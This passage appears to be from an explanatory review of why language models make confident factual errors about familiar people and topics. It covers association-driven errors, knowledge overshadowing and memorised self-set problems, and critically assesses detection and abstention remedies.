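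To find out how common such errors are, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, put 12,293 questions to two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each question asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The researchers sorted the answers into three groups:

| Group | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
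| Association-driven errors, which depend strongly on the person named | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Other errors, which depend on the person less | 7,381 | 7,655 |

A model's wrong answer about a person can come from a real association or from a guess. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is probably drawing on his real association with the city, although he was born in Honolulu. A model that says Brenda Johnston, a name it doesn't recognize, was born in Portland is probably naming a plausible city.

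To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention from the person's name, so that the model had to predict the answer without drawing on it. They then measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ × *D*(before, average) + ½ × *D*(after, average)

Here "average" is the midpoint of the two sets of probabilities, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result, measured in bits, is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two sets don't overlap. An error counted as association-driven if this value was above the average for correct answers.

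This threshold is strict because it is the average for correct answers, and many correct answers must fall below it. The "other errors" therefore probably include some that depend moderately on the person. A high divergence also does not prove that the model had learned anything about the person, because a surname alone can suggest a nationality and therefore a plausible name for the father.

The researchers then compared how information moved through the network in each group. Correct answers and association-driven errors looked very similar, while the other errors drew much less on the name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that part of this similarity comes from their sorting, since they used attention from the name to define the groups. To check the result another way, they disrupted the activity at the name and at the end of the prompt, and correct answers and association-driven errors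 again responded similarly. The test at the name is not fully independent of the sorting, because disrupting a name's activity also changes what attention can copy from it.

A simpler method is to measure the overall size of Llama's activity at the name without disrupting it. That size was about the same for correct answers and association-driven errors, but up to about 5% smaller for the other errors.

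### More common among famous people

Cheang and colleagues also divided the people into three bands by Wikipedia page views. These are Llama's results for the lowest and highest bands:

| | Least viewed | Most viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Association-driven errors | 1% | 14% |
| Other errors | 94% | 34% |

The model was wrong far less often about famous people, but a larger share of its errors about them were driven by association. That share rose from about 1% in the lowest band to 29% in the highest.

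These figures also give a rough idea of how useful a familiarity signal could be. If a signal let the model abstain on all of the "other errors" and nothing else, accuracy on the questions it answered about the most-viewed people would rise from 52% to 79%. The remaining errors would all be association-driven, and the model would treat those answers just as it treats the correct ones.

### Why these errors are hard to detect

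The researchers tested five ways of telling correct answers from errors, using equal numbers of each. Three were classifiers trained on Llama's internal activity or attention. The other two used the answer's probability and the person's page views. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Detector | Correct vs association-driven | Correct vs other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
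| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activity at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views alone scored 0.87 on the other errors, so the detectors could owe much of their success there to distinguishing famous people from obscure ones. Page views did not help detect association-driven errors, because those errors concern people about as famous as the ones the model gets right.

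The comparison with association-driven errors is therefore a rough version of the test that controls for fame. The best classifier still scored 0.69 on it, which suggests that Llama's activity contains a little information about correctness beyond fame. But that information may be about the type of question. For example, if the model made more of these errors about fathers than about birth dates, a classifier could score above 0.5 by detecting which of the two a question was about. In Mistral, the same classifier scored 0.63 on association-driven errors and 0.92 on the others.

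The sorting method probably contributes to the score of 0.49 for the probability of the answer, so the score is weaker evidence than it seems that token-probability confidence cannot catch these errors. Blocking the name can move a confident prediction much further than an unsure one. If a model gives its answer a probability of 80% with the name and 10% without it, the divergence is about 0.40 (treating all other answers as one). If it gives 20% with the name and 10% without it, the divergence is only about 0.01. The test therefore tends to place confident errors in the association-driven group, where confidence would naturally be a poor guide.

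Repeating the question helped only slightly. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question and measured how well the answers agreed, the AUROC was 0.62 for association-driven errors and 0.84 for the others. The researchers did not test stated confidence.

### Training models to abstain on them

Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama to abstain. They trained one version on 1,000 association-driven errors and another on 1,000 errors that were not association-driven, replacing each wrong answer with a refusal. They also trained both versions on 1,000 correct answers, which they left unchanged. They tested each version on 200 new questions from each group.

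The version trained on association-driven errors declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. The version trained on the other errors declined 82% of the questions that had produced those other errors. It also declined 28% of the questions that had produced association-driven errors and 29.5% of those the original model had answered correctly, so its abstentions did not help distinguish association-driven errors from correct answers.

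Applying those rates to 100 questions about the most-viewed people gives a sense of the practical effect:

| | Before training | Still answered after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52 | 37 |
| Association-driven errors | 14 | 10 |
| Other errors | 34 | 6 |

Accuracy on the answered questions would rise from 52% to about 70%, but the model would lose 15 correct answers. Association-driven errors would also make up more than 60% of the remaining errors, up from 29%. The estimate assumes that the training works equally well on famous and obscure people, which the researchers did not test.

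Increasing model size may not solve the problem. Ni and colleagues found a link between joint mentions and confidence in wrong answers about films and songs, and among the Qwen2.5 models this link was no weaker at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

### When a common fact displaces a rarer one

Some of these errors may arise because one association crowds out another. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* gives the example of a model that is asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answers Kim Jong Un. The model responds to "North Korea" and neglects "singer". Similarly, when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", it named Kaplan instead of the correct author, Yi Tay. Kaplan's own paper on scaling laws is much better known.

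The researchers define knowledge overshadowing using pairs of facts that share some of their words, such as "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". Overshadowing occurs when the model neglects the distinctive word, "Groundhog", and gives the commoner ending, "Year". They measure it with a relative error rate:

*R* = share of prompts about the rarer fact that get the common answer ÷ share of prompts about the common fact that get it

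In models trained from scratch on artificial text, *R* followed

*R* = *α* × log(*P*/*P*₀)

where *P* is how many times more often the common fact appeared, *α* is the slope and *P*₀ is a constant. The researchers tested ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. The line cannot continue rising indefinitely, because the error rate cannot exceed 100%.

*R* also rose with the logarithm of the model's size and with the logarithm of the prompt's length relative to its distinctive part. One example of the effect of length is a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat is already dead when it is put in the box. GPT-4o correctly gave the cat no chance of being alive when the question was short, but answered 50%, as in the usual version with a live cat, when the question described the box's other contents at length. The model cannot have lacked the relevant fact, because the question stated that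 the cat was dead.

The law also predicted error rates in fine-tuned models fairly well. The researchers fitted it to the artificial text, then applied it to tasks about times, places, logic and other subjects. The predictions were off by 8.0% of the true rate on average, so for a true rate of 50%, a typical prediction would be off by about 4 percentage points.

In these fine-tuning sets, each rarer fact appeared once, while its competitors appeared 2 to 100 times. So a model's error on a fact can depend on its exposure to other facts, even when its exposure to that fact stays the same. This fits the exposure experiment by Tong and colleagues, in which a frequent association shifted a model's preference between two names. But some of the effect could have a simpler cause than competition between associations. One training set placed five unrelated events in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul.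 A model that answers "Dubai" for every event may have learned only that Dubai is the usual answer.

The evidence from ordinary pretraining is much weaker. The researchers gave an OLMo model five prompts and searched its training corpus for mentions of the categories in them. When they asked for outstanding male nurses, the model's list included a woman and several soccer players. The search found about 22 mentions of female nurses for every mention of a male one. When they asked for female AI scientists, the model named two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. But the search found 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones, so either it missed many mentions or the model had no knowledge of female AI scientists to be overshadowed. Five prompts chosen by the researchers cannot show how common the pattern is.

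### Problems the models set themselves

Familiarity might also raise a model's confidence that it can solve a problem. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale asked four models to write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they were confident of solving. The models then confirmed that they could. A program altered each problem three times by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and changing the numbers by about 15%. Experts removed altered versions that had become harder or inconsistent.

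The models then had to solve each altered problem or mark it as infeasible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked 46% as infeasible, Mistral Large 58%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79% each. Kale concludes that the models had memorised the original problems and mistaken this for an ability to solve them.

The results show that the models' judgments of what they can do are unstable, but memorisation is only one possible explanation. Kale inferred memorisation from the changed judgments and did not check whether the original problems, or ones like them, appeared in the models' training data. The final step also tested only the altered problems, and it used a different prompt from the one in which the models had declared the originals solvable. Given the new prompt, some models might have marked their original problems as infeasible too.

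It is also unclear which judgment was wrong. If a model could solve both versions, it was right to be confident about the original and too cautious about the altered one. Showing that memorisation inflated its confidence would require evidence that it could not solve problems of that kind, but Kale's scores measure only changes in judgment, not whether the solutions were right.

### Three causes and their remedies

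A confident error about a familiar name can have at least three causes, and they need different remedies. The blocking test that Cheang and colleagues used cannot tell them apart, because it shows whether an answer depends on the name but not whether the model has stored the right answer.

A model can recognise a name without having learned the facts about it. This seems to have happened when GPT-4o recognised the hacking contest Hackergame but invented names for its challenges. Pretraining encourages such answers. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that a rare fact has little influence on training, and that a model can often reduce its prediction error more by learning a plausible general answer than by learning the fact itself. For example, it may learn that someone born in 18th-century France was probably a peasant without learning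 who the person was.

Rephrasing the question cannot supply a missing fact, so the model needs outside information or has to abstain. Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods of detecting or correcting errors on two models. When no rephrasing had produced the right answer, methods based on uncertainty corrected only 2–4% of the errors they flagged. Methods that added outside knowledge corrected about 20%, which suggests this knowledge often did not include the missing fact.

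Kim and colleagues found a larger effect when they added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The share of wrong answers that the models never corrected or expressed doubt about fell from 36% to 4%. This measure is generous to the models, because it excludes a question if the model expressed doubt under even one rephrasing.

A system that consults documents only for obscure subjects, as in the experiment by Mallen and colleagues, would miss many of these errors because it would rely on the model's memory for famous people. Abstention training may need to pair questions a model can answer about a famous person with questions it cannot answer about the same person. Otherwise, the model could learn to abstain only when a name is unfamiliar.

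**The model stored the fact but does not recall it.** A model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Such failures are less common for famous subjects but still occur. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro without thinking failed to recall about 15% of the facts it had stored from the most popular pages. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) likewise found only a weak link between lower page views and more frequent failures to retrieve known facts.

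The way a program picks tokens can also hide a stored fact. Badhe and colleagues point to filters that discard improbable tokens. Suppose a filter keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%. If more probable wrong names already account for 92%, the right name, at 4%, will never appear, however often someone repeats the question.

Rewording the question or letting the model think first may be enough to correct these errors without new information. The uncertainty-based methods that Kim and colleagues tested corrected about 30% of the errors they flagged when at least one rephrasing had produced the right answer.

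**A stronger association overrides the correct answer.** The dead cat in Schrödinger's box is a clear example, as are the questions by Tong and colleagues in which a model knew the relevant facts but a misleading phrase pointed to the wrong scientist. Asking again probably won't help much if the phrase keeps producing the same wrong answer. Removing or rewording it may work better, but the user has to know which phrase is misleading.

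The researchers who studied overshadowing developed a method, CoDA, that looks for the neglected words automatically. It hides parts of the prompt one at a time. When it finds a part that the model seems to be neglecting, it scores each possible next token by how much that part raises its probability:

score = log(probability with the full prompt) − log(probability with the neglected part hidden)

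Suppose someone asks a model to name a famous African researcher in machine learning. Given the full question, the model assigns a probability of 30% to Yoshua Bengio, who is not African, and 5% to an African researcher. With "African" hidden, the probabilities are 40% and 0.5%. The method picks the African researcher because including the word "African" makes that answer ten times as likely, while making Bengio less likely. On an artificial test its developers created, the method raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 20.8% to 46.8%. It can only work if the model has some knowledge of the right answer.

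Counting how often two names appear together in outside text can help check a model's answers. For ChatGPT's answers about film directors, Ni and colleagues found a median of 9 Wikipedia articles mentioning both names when the answer was correct and 2 when it was wrong. Across six models, adding Wikipedia counts of popularity and joint mentions to token-probability confidence raised the share of film answers correctly judged right or wrong from 81.9% to 91.4%. For basketball players' birthplaces, the share rose only from 68.7% to 71.8%.

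Using the counts also lowered average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254 across all three subjects. Recalibrating the original confidence without the counts produced most of that drop, lowering the average to 0.305.

The causes can overlap, because a stronger association more easily overrides a fact the model has stored weakly. Researchers could still narrow down the cause of a single error. For Karpathy, they could give the model the title of one of his papers and ask who wrote it. If it named Karpathy, it must have stored the connection, so the original error would have come from failed recall or a competing association. They could then ask for a paper of his that is unrelated to ImageNet, to see whether the model gives the right title when the competing one no longer fits.
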